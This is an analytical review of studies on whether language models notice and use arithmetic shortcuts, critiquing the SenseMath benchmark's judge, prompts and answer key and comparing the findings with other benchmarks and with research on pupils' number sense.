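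Shortcut usage rates on four-digit questions:

| Model | Strong items, step-by-step | Strong items, number-sense | Control items, step-by-step | Control items, number-sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 77% | 18% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 68% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 86% | 25% | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B | 39% | 86% | 33% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 78% | 24% | 69% |

Zhuang and colleagues report in their abstract that models use shortcuts spontaneously "in fewer than 40% of cases". That is true for two- and four-digit numbers, but on strong items the rate rose to 36–60% at eight digits and was 37–59% at sixteen. The researchers suggest that models find more shortcuts on their own as problems get harder, which would be a sensible default.

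The control items suggest a less favorable explanation. Under the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's usage rate on them rose from 1% at four digits to 37% at eight and 48% at sixteen, even though the longer control items contained no more intended shortcuts than the shorter ones. Given two sixteen-digit numbers, a model may estimate instead of calculating exactly, and a judge that counts estimates as shortcuts would then record a higher rate.

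The number-sense prompt had a similar effect. For four of the five models, it raised the rate of attempted shortcuts more on control items than on strong items, and the final rate was also higher on control items. So the prompt made the models try shortcuts much more often, but not mainly where the numbers suited a shortcut.

### What the judge counted

The judge's instructions were to count solutions that skip full calculation steps, use approximate values or rely on properties such as whether a number is odd or even, but not solutions that "calculate exact values". Taken literally, this excludes some of the best shortcuts. For example, subtracting 37 from 3,700 to find 99 × 37 makes good use of the problem's structure and gives exactly 3,663.

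The models sometimes used exact shortcuts under the step-by-step prompt. Qwen3-30B often rewrote 99 × 37 as (100 − 1) × 37, and GPT-4o-mini, partway through 3,456 + 7,891 − 7,889, used the fact that the last two numbers differ by 2. If the judge followed its instructions literally, it missed these solutions. It would probably have missed more under the step-by-step prompt, because the number-sense prompt encourages estimates, which the judge was supposed to count. Part of the jump from 20–39% to 68–86% could therefore be a change from exact shortcuts to approximate ones.

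To check the judge's classifications, the researchers had one annotator classify 100 solutions to four-digit questions, using a broader definition of a shortcut that included exact methods such as splitting 99 into 100 − 1. The annotator found shortcuts in 40% of the solutions written under the step-by-step prompt and 88% of those written under the number-sense prompt.

These figures cover strong and control items together, so they should be compared with the judge's average over both, which was about 26% under the step-by-step prompt and 79% under the number-sense prompt. The judge therefore found an increase of 53 or 54 points, and the annotator found one of 48. The prompt has a large effect by either measure, but models seem to use shortcuts by default more often than the judge found. How much more often is uncertain, because the annotator's 40% is based on only 50 solutions and has a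 margin of error of about 14 points either way.

Zhuang and colleagues accept that the judge was stricter than the annotator and describe the resulting shortcut rates as conservative lower bounds. They attribute the difference mainly to the judge sometimes treating rounding, such as changing 4,770 to 4,800, as ordinary calculation. This addresses the objection that the judge counted too many solutions as shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often the judge missed exact shortcuts.

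They also report a correlation of 0.85 between the annotator's rates and the judge's across twenty combinations of model, prompt and version, but this is limited evidence that the two agree on individual solutions. Each combination contains only five of the annotator's solutions, so changing one label moves a rate by 20 percentage points. The annotator and the judge both found many more shortcuts under the number-sense prompt, and that difference alone could produce a high correlation even if they often disagreed about individual solutions.

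*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) more thoroughly checked a judge used for a related task, deciding whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem follow the same approach. Two people from a group of 17 annotators labeled each of 80 pairs of solutions. They agreed on 64 pairs (80%), and the judge got only two of those wrong. Across all 80 pairs, the judge matched the final human labels 85% of the time. The researchers then repeated the parts of their study that relied on the judge, using a different company's model, and their conclusions held.

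*SenseMath* used only one annotator, so its results can't show how often two people would agree on what counts as a shortcut. The category may be harder to apply than it looks. For example, the annotator and the judge both classed finding 25% of 51,340 by dividing by 4 as calculation, but other people might call it a shortcut.

Zhuang and colleagues also searched the solutions for words associated with shortcuts, which appeared in 11% of solutions under the strict prompt, 46% under the step-by-step prompt and 87% under the number-sense prompt. The order is the same as before, but a solution's wording doesn't reliably show its method. Lee and colleagues found that after light rewording, two solutions with the same approach could score lower on standard measures of text similarity than two with different approaches. A model that has just read the words "number sense" and "estimation" may also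 repeat them whatever method it uses.

### Whether shortcuts explain the gains in accuracy

Encouraging the three more capable models to use shortcuts improved their accuracy on strong items, as would be expected if they had shortcuts available but failed to use them. The table gives accuracy on these items, with the step-by-step prompt before the arrow and the number-sense prompt after it.

| Model | 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits | 16 digits |
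|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% → 92% | 78% → 84% | 75% → 82% | 67% → 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% → 100% | 88% → 96% | 80% → 95% | 74% → 86% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% → 100% | 68% → 73% | 57% → 74% | 48% → 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% → 98% | 74% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 56% → 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% → 74% | 66% → 59% | 62% → 57% | 51% → 55% |

Each percentage covers 400 questions, so a change of one or two points is only four to eight answers and means little. Larger changes are harder to dismiss. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-30B gained 15 and 17 points at eight digits, while Llama-3.1-8B lost between 5 and 8 points at every length except sixteen digits. Qwen3-8B stayed about level on strong items but fell from 65% to 53% on four-digit control items.

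Qwen3-8B's results are consistent with a model that tries shortcuts everywhere. The shortcuts work often enough on strong items to make up for the calculation it skips, but they fail on control items. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that models of this size lack robust number sense. The instruction to keep reasoning brief may also have hurt these models, since a weak model that writes less has less room to work out the answer. Llama-3.1-8B's drop in accuracy on two-digit numbers suggests this, because such numbers need no shortcut and the model already got 82% right.

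Zhuang and colleagues say on their project's website that the strategies models are encouraged to use succeed only where a valid shortcut exists. The eight-digit results for Qwen3-30B, one of the larger models, support this. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on strong items (from 57% to 74%) but by only 5 on control items (from 47% to 52%).

The number-sense prompt helped GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini at least as much on questions without an intended shortcut as on questions with one. At eight digits, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 80% to 95% on strong items, which have the shortcut, and from 65% to 83% on control items, which don't. GPT-4o-mini gained 7 points on both. The prompt therefore wasn't mainly helping these models exploit the shortcut. Zhuang and colleagues took GPT-4.1-mini's roughly equal gains on all three versions as a sign that its reasoning had genuinely improved.

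Estimation is one of at least two other explanations. The wrong options in most arithmetic questions share their final digits with the right answer, so they differ from it in the earlier digits. Where the differences are large, a rough estimate is enough to choose the right option, even with awkward numbers such as 33 and 87. Estimating takes some feel for the size of numbers, but it doesn't use the relation among particular numbers that the matched versions were built to test.

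The other explanation is that Zhuang and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by the school method takes 64 single-digit multiplications and a long addition. A model that writes out every step can reach the limit before it states an answer, while a brief estimate fits easily. If the step-by-step prompt led to more unfinished answers, the number-sense prompt would raise accuracy on both strong and control items, and more for long numbers than for short ones. GPT-4.1-mini's results show both patterns up to eight digits.

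The researchers acknowledge this problem for the strict prompt, under which the downloadable models reached the output limit on 30–60% of the questions. GPT-4.1-mini seems to have had trouble too, since its accuracy on control items under the strict prompt fell from 90% at four digits to 29% at eight. The step-by-step prompt had the same limit, but it probably affected the results less because the models did not have to show every digit.

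Forbidding shortcuts worked surprisingly well at four digits, where the limit mattered less for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o-mini got about 90% of the strong items right under the strict prompt, compared with 84% under the number-sense prompt and 78% under the step-by-step prompt. The strict prompt's lead was larger on control items, with 87% against 63% and 65%. GPT-4.1-mini did best on strong items with the number-sense prompt (96%, against 91% with the strict one) but best on control items with the strict prompt (90%, against 83%).

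So the step-by-step prompt didn't bring out these models' best calculation, and its results are a weak baseline for judging shortcuts. GPT-4o-mini would have gained more from calculating carefully than from looking for a shortcut.

The gains also came disproportionately from a few kinds of question. At eight digits, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on comparing fractions rose from 32% to 84%, because the number-sense prompt led it to compare both fractions with a reference point such as 1/2 instead of cross-multiplying. Its accuracy rose by 26 points on questions where it could rule out options. Because the eight categories are the same size, these two account for nearly 10 of the 15 points it gained overall. GPT-4o-mini got slightly worse on questions about estimating the size of a result. The gains therefore vary widely between shortcuts, and the strongest evidence of unused ability concerns fractions.

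Zhuang and colleagues have published the four-digit questions, so other researchers can repeat the test with a higher length limit and a judge that counts exact shortcuts. The questions alone can't settle the problems with the original limit and judge, because that depends on what the models wrote. The project's website repeats the main findings but doesn't discuss these problems.

### A default or an inability

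Even if we knew that a model used a shortcut in exactly 30% of cases, it might still be able to find one in the other 70%. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, studied the difference between what a model does and what it can do, using logic puzzles and planning problems with several correct solutions. In one task, a model had to match five entities with five values, given facts such as "E1 is not in V2". The facts left two, four or six valid arrangements, and the prompt made clear that any of them would do.

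Six open-weight models each answered every problem 32 times. If they had chosen at random among the valid arrangements, the most common arrangement would have made up about 57% of the valid answers on problems with two solutions and 26% on problems with six. The actual shares were 21 to 47 percentage points higher. Different models also tended to favour the same arrangement.

Hou and Tang then added facts that ruled out every arrangement except one, a technique they call cueing. On problems with six solutions, the least common arrangements had appeared in only 4–10% of the three main models' answers. With a cue, those models produced the required arrangement 95–100% of the time, regardless of how rarely they had given it before, so they could still produce the other solutions even though they favoured one without a cue.

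Hou and Tang acknowledge that giving extra facts as a cue makes a puzzle easier, so success shows only that the model can reach a solution with help. But when the researchers asked for a different solution without adding facts, four of the models had covered 56–75% of the valid arrangements by their second attempt. Results varied more on public planning tasks such as arranging meetings and trips, where some models may have had more trouble producing the rarer solutions.

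The comparison with arithmetic is only an analogy, because the puzzles involve different answers, whereas the two ways of calculating 98 × 14 lead to the same one. Still, the puzzles show that a rate can be as low as 4% even when ability is near perfect. The kind of cue also matters. To cue the shortcut for 98 × 14 as directly as Hou and Tang cued their solutions, a researcher would have to tell the model to treat 98 as 100 − 2, but the ability in question is noticing that 98 is close to 100.

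The number-sense prompt is a better test in this respect because the model still has to find the shortcut itself. When GPT-4.1-mini switches from cross-multiplying fractions to comparing them with 1/2, it hasn't been told that both fractions are near 1/2, so it must already have been able to recognize that. For this model and this kind of question, low use of the shortcut under the step-by-step prompt reflects the model's default method.

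A general prompt is much less informative when it fails. Hou and Tang told five models to choose among the valid solutions at random, and the variety of their answers to the puzzles about entities and values hardly changed. When they instead told the models which entities and values to try first, the share of answers that matched the first solution reached in that order rose by 39 to 91 percentage points. The models could therefore produce other solutions, even though the general prompt didn't get them to do so.

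The same may be true of Llama-3.1-8B, which ruled out options in only 4% of the relevant questions even under the number-sense prompt. Zhuang and colleagues infer that most models lack this skill entirely. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to check the last digit of each option before multiplying would be a fairer test of whether it can.

Stronger models also sometimes solve problems inefficiently. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) collected 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers that can often be solved either with an insight or by trying many possibilities. They tested models including two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. In many cases the models found the insight, but they sometimes tried possibilities one by one when a neater solution existed. The researchers suggest this may be because training rewards a correct final answer rather than an elegant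 method.

Hints specific to each problem usually helped. R1's accuracy on the mathematical brainteasers rose from 67% to 72%, and o3's from 80% to 83%. Han and colleagues take this to mean that even the strongest models had missed some of the necessary insights. That would be a limit on the models' ability and not just their default approach, although o3 presumably didn't need the hint for most of the problems it solved with one.

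In *SenseMath*, the best sign that a model sees a problem's structure without help may be which problems it uses shortcuts on, rather than how often it uses them. On four-digit problems with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1-mini used shortcuts on 20% of strong items, where a clean shortcut existed, 4% of weak items, and 1% of control items, where none did. The difference between strong and control items, about 80 of 400 versus 4 of 400, is far too large to be chance. The model rarely took a shortcut, but when it did, the numbers nearly always allowed one. Under the number-sense prompt, the rates were 68%, 50% and 70%, so the model was no longer selective.

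## Whether models can tell when a shortcut applies

A model may recognize that a shortcut works and still do the full calculation, so its choice of method is only indirect evidence of whether it can tell when a shortcut applies. Zhuang and colleagues therefore also asked models directly whether a shortcut would work, and had them make up problems that allow one.

### Saying yes to nearly everything

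In the first judgment task, each model answered YES or NO to whether it could solve a problem "significantly faster" with mental math or a clever observation than by computing step by step. It then gave a one-sentence reason. The correct answer was YES for strong items and NO for control items. After filtering, 251 questions remained. The five models were the same as before: GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B from 2025.

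| Model | YES on strong items | YES on control items | Difference (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 0 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 84% | 5 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 100% | −2 | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B | 97% | 96% | 1 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 79% | 4 | 61% |

In psychologists' terms, a YES to a strong item is a hit and a YES to a control item is a false alarm. The hit rate alone means little, since a model can reach 100% by never answering NO, as GPT-4o-mini did. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate gives 100 points for perfect judgment and about 0 for a model whose answers don't depend on the numbers, whether it always answers YES, always answers NO or answers at random. The models' differences run from −2 to 5 points. Only about 85 of the questions called for NO, so the margin of error on GPT-4.1-mini's 5 points is roughly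 10 points either way. There is no clear evidence that any of the models could distinguish the two kinds of problem.

Overall accuracy hides this. Suppose that YES is the right answer to a share *p* of the questions, and that a model says YES to a share *r* of them regardless of what they ask. Its expected accuracy is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

GPT-4o-mini answered YES to every problem and scored 66%, so *p*, the share of problems where YES is correct, must be about 0.66. With that value, a model that guesses YES at random with probability *r* would score 50% at *r* = 0.5, and its accuracy would rise to 66% as *r* approaches 1. No model scored above 66%. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest accuracy, although it separated the two kinds of problem slightly better than GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest.

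Zhuang and colleagues blame "over-rationalisation", meaning that a model can always invent a plausible reason why a shortcut works. But the models answered before they gave a reason, so the written reason can't have produced the answer. If the models had to look for a shortcut before answering, they might say NO when they found none.

Another possible cause is a general bias toward answering yes. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. They calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions whose right answer was YES and those whose right answer was NO, then reported the lower figure. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0% on this measure, and one that guesses at random scores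 50%. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 50%. On the strong and control items in the table above, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B score 0% on the same measure, Qwen3-30B 4%, GPT-4.1-mini 16% and Llama-3.1-8B 21%.

Two of these models appear in both studies. Qwen3-8B also leaned towards YES on the logic questions, getting 67% right where the answer was YES and 40% where it was NO. Llama-3.1-8B hardly leaned either way (49% and 47%), and GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards NO. Hasan and colleagues also cite *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models tend to answer NO in English, whereas people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. A general habit of answering YES may therefore explain part of Qwen3-8B's result, but not why all five models answered YES to at least 79% of the control items. The question itself probably encouraged that answer.

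### Recognising a shortcut in a finished solution

In the second judgment task, the model classified a finished solution to a given problem as SHORTCUT or COMPUTATION. Zhuang and colleagues gave this 80-item task only to the two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini classified 91% of the solutions correctly. It labelled 91% of the shortcuts and 8% of the ordinary calculations as SHORTCUT, a gap of 83 points, compared with 5 in the first task.

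GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether a solution used a shortcut 70% of the time. It recognised 94% of the shortcuts but also called 42% of the ordinary calculations shortcuts. These figures imply that only about a third of the solutions used a shortcut, so a model that always answered COMPUTATION would have scored about 67%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was barely higher, but its answers did depend on the solutions, because it applied the shortcut label 52 percentage points more often to shortcuts than to ordinary calculations.

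Zhuang and colleagues conclude that models can identify a shortcut after the fact but can't reliably predict when one is appropriate. That is plausible, because a solution that contains 1,400 − 28 already shows the shortcut. But the two prompts also differed. When the researchers asked about finished solutions, they explained what counts as a shortcut, listing estimation, cancellation, structural insight and a few other methods. They gave no definition when they asked for predictions, and GPT-4.1-mini might have done better on that task with one. A finished solution may also contain words such as "approximately" that reveal the method, so the model doesn't have to think about the numbers.

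### Whether the answer key is fair

The answer key lists NO for 47 × 40, but YES is defensible because one can multiply 47 by 4 and add a zero. On their project's website, Zhuang and colleagues describe the task as judging whether a problem can be solved "via a number-sense shortcut", which is narrower than the question they asked the models. Even under that description, splitting 40 into 4 × 10 could count as a shortcut.

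Other published control items have shortcuts too. A solver can find the right option for 33 × 87 by its size, or by noticing that the product must end in 1 and be a multiple of 3. In 20 + 93 + __ = 59 + 49, moving 1 from 49 to 59 turns the right side into 60 + 48, or 108. The known numbers on the left add up to 113, so the missing number is −5.

For 71 + 28 − 118, NO is the more reasonable answer, because the ordinary method is so short that no shortcut could be significantly faster. The same reasoning would make NO defensible for some strong items, such as 23 + 22 = __ + 18, since "mental math" and "computing step by step" are often the same thing with two-digit numbers.

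Benchmarks often have flaws. Experts re-examined six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), found flaws in all of them, and concluded that the published scores substantially understated what the best models could do.

But a flawed answer key probably can't explain the whole result. A model with perfect judgment that read the question broadly would say YES only to control items that have some other quick method. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B said YES to every control item, so every one would need such a method. This is conceivable if the questions contained only small numbers, but not if they included multiplications such as 4,321 × 5,678.

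When these models had to answer a vague question immediately, their answers seem to have depended very little on whether the intended shortcut was there. The models may still have been able to tell. A model that says YES to both 98 × 34 and 47 × 40 may be much more confident about 98 × 34, and a one-word answer doesn't show that. GPT-4.1-mini's results give some reason to suspect that it could tell. It said YES to most control items, but when it solved four-digit problems under the step-by-step prompt, it used shortcuts almost only where the numbers allowed one.

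### A question that would settle the matter

A better test would name the shortcut and define when it applies. For example, a researcher could describe rounding one factor to a nearby multiple of 100 and correcting for the difference, then ask the model whether the correction needs only a one-digit multiplier. It does for 98 × 34, where the correction is 2 × 34, but not for 73 × 34, where it is 27 × 34. The right answer would then not depend on whether some other quick method existed.

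With a definition this precise, a model could pass by checking how far a number is from 100. The test would therefore need problems that look suitable for a shortcut but aren't. In 71 + 28 − 27, the last two numbers nearly cancel, but in 71 + 28 + 27 they don't, because both are added. A model that says the cancellation shortcut works in both cases is reacting to how close the numbers are, not to whether one is subtracted from the other.

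Showing the problems in pairs would deal with the bias towards YES. If a model has to choose whether the method would simplify 98 × 34 or 73 × 34 more, a habit of agreeing can't help it, and swapping the order would reveal any preference for the first option. The researcher should also try several wordings. Hasan and colleagues found that replacing "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in their questions lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 79% to 18%. The wording with "not" is ambiguous in English, since "Is it not correct that…?" can invite agreement.

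Finally, the model should be allowed to reason before it answers, and it should then solve the same problems. If it still chose the wrong problem about half the time, that would be strong evidence of weak structural competence. If it chose well, the 84–100% false alarm rates of the four most YES-prone models would seem to result from the question itself.

### Making up problems that allow a shortcut

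Zhuang and colleagues also gave each model 96 prompts. Each prompt described a kind of shortcut, gave an example, and asked for a new pair of problems, one where the shortcut worked and one where it failed. A program then checked whether the shortcut worked and failed where it should, whether both stated answers were right, whether the two problems matched in form, and whether they were new and of the required length.

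| Model | Strong answer right | Control answer right | Shortcut works in strong problem | Shortcut fails in control problem | Problems match | Passed all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 65% | 73% | 66% | 87% | 76% | 23 of 96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 64% | 55% | 83% | 71% | 19 of 96 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 79% | 67% | 80% | 75% | 17 of 96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 48% | 46% | 82% | 73% | 9 of 96 |
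| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 46% | 38% | 83% | 52% | 2 of 96 |

The totals are low partly because a pair had to pass every check. A model that passed each of six unrelated checks 80% of the time would pass all six only 26% of the time. Depending on the model, 54% to 75% of pairs passed four or five checks.

Four of the five models failed most often by writing a strong problem in which the shortcut didn't work. Zhuang and colleagues describe this as far more frequent than the other failures, but wrong answers to the strong problem were often nearly as common. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, wrote a strong problem without a working shortcut 33% of the time and gave a wrong answer 30% of the time. For Qwen3-30B, wrong answers were slightly more common than shortcuts that didn't work. The task therefore also measures procedural competence, because the models had to calculate long products exactly. All five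 models did well at writing a control problem that blocked the shortcut, but this is easy because most numbers don't suit any particular shortcut.

Zhuang and colleagues published one set of responses in full. The prompt was about estimating a product by rounding both factors to a nearby power of ten. Qwen3-30B chose 10,200 × 9,800, which is close to 10,000 × 10,000, and passed all six checks. Llama-3.1-8B chose 8,500 × 9,600 and rounded both numbers to 10,000, which overestimates the product by more than a fifth. It was fair to fail this response, because the numbers look round but don't suit the method.

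Two other failures are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote 4,800 × 2,100 and rounded it to 5,000 × 2,000. The estimate is within 1% of the right answer, but the pair failed because 5,000 and 2,000 aren't powers of ten. Rounding to convenient numbers is a legitimate shortcut in a different category of *SenseMath*, so the model had found a useful structure but not the one it was asked for. Qwen3-8B wrote 2,500 × 4,000, which is easy because 25 × 4 is 100, and this failed for the same reason. But the model's explanation gave no sign that it knew why the problem was easy. It rounded both numbers to 10,000, which would make the estimate ten times too large.

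The program was also too lenient in places. It accepted 24,537,538 as the product of 4,321 and 5,678, which is 24,534,638. Four of the five control answers in this set were wrong by less than 0.1%, and all four passed. If the program had required exact answers, even Qwen3-30B's pair would have failed. The number of full passes is a rough measure of structural competence, with errors in both directions. The explanations are more revealing, because 2,500 is not close to 10,000 on any reading of the task.

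### Problems changed so that the familiar method fails

Another test is whether models notice, while solving a problem, that a familiar method no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two versions of each problem, each with a small change. The original method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one. A second annotator checked every answer.

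In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting around a table. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them occupy consecutive seats, so the probability that the three sit together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens in two of the six possible orders. The answer is therefore 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the other ten, it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

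Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them from 2024, without calculators or code. All of them did worse when the original method no longer worked, as these five show:

| Model | Original problems | Original method still works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
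| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 32% | 10% |

These drops overstate how poorly models judge whether a method applies, because the annotators deliberately made the hard versions require more advanced mathematics. A solver who never misapplied a method could still do worse on them. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation, in which they include applying a learned technique without checking that it still fits.

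For o1-mini, 40% of its 56 errors of this type would be about 22 problems, or 8% of the benchmark. With only 20 errors inspected, the true figure could be from about 4% to 13%. Some of these errors have little to do with methods. In one, o1-mini misread the question and listed two solutions, 10 and 13, when the altered problem asked only for the smallest.

The researchers also showed models the original problem and its solution before the hard version. With this example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously got wrong, but missed 24 it had previously solved. For GPT-4o, the numbers were 41 and 31. Huang and colleagues think the old solution misled the models on the problems they newly missed. Some answers would probably change on any second attempt, so not all of those losses are due to the example. Still, the old solution helped much less where it no longer applied. It raised Claude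 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 25 points on the simple versions and by 11 on the hard ones.

### Rejecting a method and using it anyway

A model may apply the wrong method because it doesn't notice that conditions have changed or because it doesn't know which method to use instead. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes using problems on 72 topics from atmospheric and environmental science. Each problem had four versions that differed by a single sentence. The standard formula worked in one version and failed in the other three, of which one gave no hint, one warned that the formula didn't hold, and one supplied the correct formula.

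One topic is the extra energy that carbon dioxide traps on Earth, which is 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀) watts per square metre, where *C*₀ is the starting concentration and *C* the new one. For a small increase, the formula is almost linear, so multiplying the increase by the initial rate works well. For a doubling from 280 parts per million, that shortcut gives 5.35, but the right answer is 5.35 × ln 2, or 3.71.

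DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model that the researchers ran without extended reasoning, was 28 percentage points less accurate on problems where the standard formula didn't hold. On those problems, 46% of its wrong answers were within 2% of the result from the standard formula. Across the 16 versions of smaller open models in the study, a warning that the formula didn't hold raised accuracy by at most about 8 points. Supplying the correct formula closed most of the gap.

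Ran and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether the standard formula was valid. It answered no in 32% of the cases where the formula failed and 6% of the cases where it held. That 26-point difference is well above zero, unlike any of the differences in Zhuang and colleagues' first task. The model still missed about two-thirds of the invalid cases. Its wrong answers matched the formula's result about as often when it had judged the formula invalid (53%) as when it had judged it valid (52%).

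An earlier benchmark from the same group, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), contains a similar mismatch. An air pollution problem specified a set of coefficients for how a plume spreads. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote that it was using them but calculated with a different set.

This makes a stated judgment poor evidence of how a model will solve a problem, but the comparison with arithmetic shortcuts is imperfect. A solver who rejects the trick with 100 for 73 × 14 can always multiply in columns, but one who rejects a physical formula may not know another and may have to use the familiar one to produce a number at all. The gap between 32% and 6% is therefore more relevant to shortcuts than the drop in accuracy is.

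A separate test used 46 textbook problems, each altered so that the usual method failed. Extended reasoning raised the share solved from 78% for GPT-5.5 and about 57% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 97–99% for both. The pattern may not hold in every field, since *MedEinst* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to keep a first diagnosis despite subtle evidence against it. But the models that answered YES to nearly every arithmetic problem had to answer before writing any reasoning, so letting them work first could change the result considerably.

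## Whether people who calculate well show the same gap

Zhuang and colleagues measure models against human number sense. Defenders of the models also compare them with people, saying that most adults would multiply 98 by 14 in columns too. For decades, psychologists and mathematics educators have studied how people, mostly children, handle such problems, and they have often found people who calculate accurately without much number sense.

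### Calculating correctly and estimating badly

In *Relationship Between Computational Performance and Number Sense Among Sixth- and Eighth-Grade Students*, Reys and Yang (1998) gave Taiwanese pupils separate tests of written computation and number sense. The pupils did significantly better on questions that required written computation than on similar questions that relied on number sense. Reys and Yang also interviewed 17 pupils and found little evidence that pupils naturally used reference points when making decisions about numbers.

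The monograph by McIntosh and colleagues contains detailed figures that Yang contributed, apparently from the same research. He tested 115 pupils aged 12 and 119 aged 14, and used the same numbers in both tests for twenty pairs of questions. Two of the pairs show how large the difference could be:

| Task | Correct at age 12 | Correct at age 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate 12/13 + 7/8 | 61% | 63% |
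| Choose the best estimate of 12/13 + 7/8 from 1, 2, 19 and 21 | 25% | 38% |
| Calculate 534.6 × 0.545 | 61% | 71% |
| Place the decimal point in 291357, given as the digits of 534.6 × 0.545 | 11% | 25% |

A lower score on one test than on another may only mean that its questions were harder. But because the same pupils answered both questions in each pair, the percentages set a minimum for how many could calculate but not estimate. If 61% of the 12-year-olds added the fractions correctly and 25% chose 2 as the estimate, at least 36% added correctly but did not choose that estimate. For the decimals, the minimum is 50%.

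Both fractions are less than 1, so their sum must be less than 2, yet 36% of the 12-year-olds chose 19, the sum of the numerators, and another 16% chose 21, the sum of the denominators. On the decimal question, 87% of them wrote 29.1357. They had probably counted one decimal place in 534.6 and three in 0.545, then put four in the answer. That rule is valid, but the question left out the final zero of the full product, 291.3570. Since 0.545 is slightly more than a half, the answer must be slightly more than 267, so a pupil who checked the size of 29.1357 would have rejected it.

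Reys and Yang (2005), in *Investigating the development of number sense in a 6th grade class*, recorded similar habits in a Taiwanese class of 29. The teacher asked five groups whether 16/17 or 18/19 was larger. One group used a common denominator and correctly compared 304/323 with 306/323, but could explain the method only as what they did in mathematics lessons. Another group decided the fractions were equal because each numerator was one less than its denominator. A third compared how far each fraction falls short of 1 (1/17 and 1/19), the same shortcut that works for 10/11 and 11/12.

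After the lesson, one pupil wrote in a diary that they used to find common denominators but could now compare fractions in their head. The pupil seems to have used the longer method because they didn't know the shortcut, not out of preference. A computation test would have given the same mark in either case.

In another lesson, no group could explain why 21/32 × 7/16 is less than 1/2. When the teacher reversed the order to 7/16 × 21/32, many pupils saw at once that 7/16 is already less than 1/2 and that multiplying it by a fraction below 1 makes it smaller. So people may also find a relation much easier to see in one order than in the other.

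The problem also appears outside Taiwan. Li (2014), in *A Comparative Analysis of British and Taiwanese Students' Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge*, found a confused and incomplete understanding of fractions even among pupils who could carry out the operations.

McIntosh and colleagues did, however, find a link between number sense and mental computation in American and Australian pupils, particularly after the age of 12. Accuracy may therefore be better evidence of number sense when people calculate in their heads than when they use paper, and a model that writes out every step is more like a pupil using paper.

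### A good pupil with false rules

Pupils can score well even when their procedures are faulty. In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) describes Benny, a 12-year-old whose teacher thought him one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny had spent four years on Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone through booklets and moved on when they scored at least 80% on a test.

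Benny converted a fraction to a decimal by adding the numerator and denominator and then placing the point. He wrote 2/10 as 1.2 and 5/10 as 1.5. By this rule 4/11 and 11/4 are both 1.5, which didn't bother him. To add decimals, he added the digits and counted the decimal places in both numbers, so .3 + .4 became .07. He also counted places when multiplying, where the method is correct, and got 8 × .4 = 3.2 and .2 × .3 × .4 = .024. A test that contained only multiplication would not have revealed his errors in addition and in converting fractions.

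Many of his answers were wrong, although he is sometimes remembered as a pupil who got the right answers for the wrong reasons. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. His marks therefore overstated his procedural competence as well as his understanding.

The way Benny's work was marked encouraged this. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 were equal, but an assistant checked his work against a key that listed only one form of each answer. He concluded that his other answers were also right "no matter what the key says", and called looking for the expected ones a "wild goose chase". Erlwanger blamed a testing programme that rewarded correct answers regardless of how pupils obtained them.

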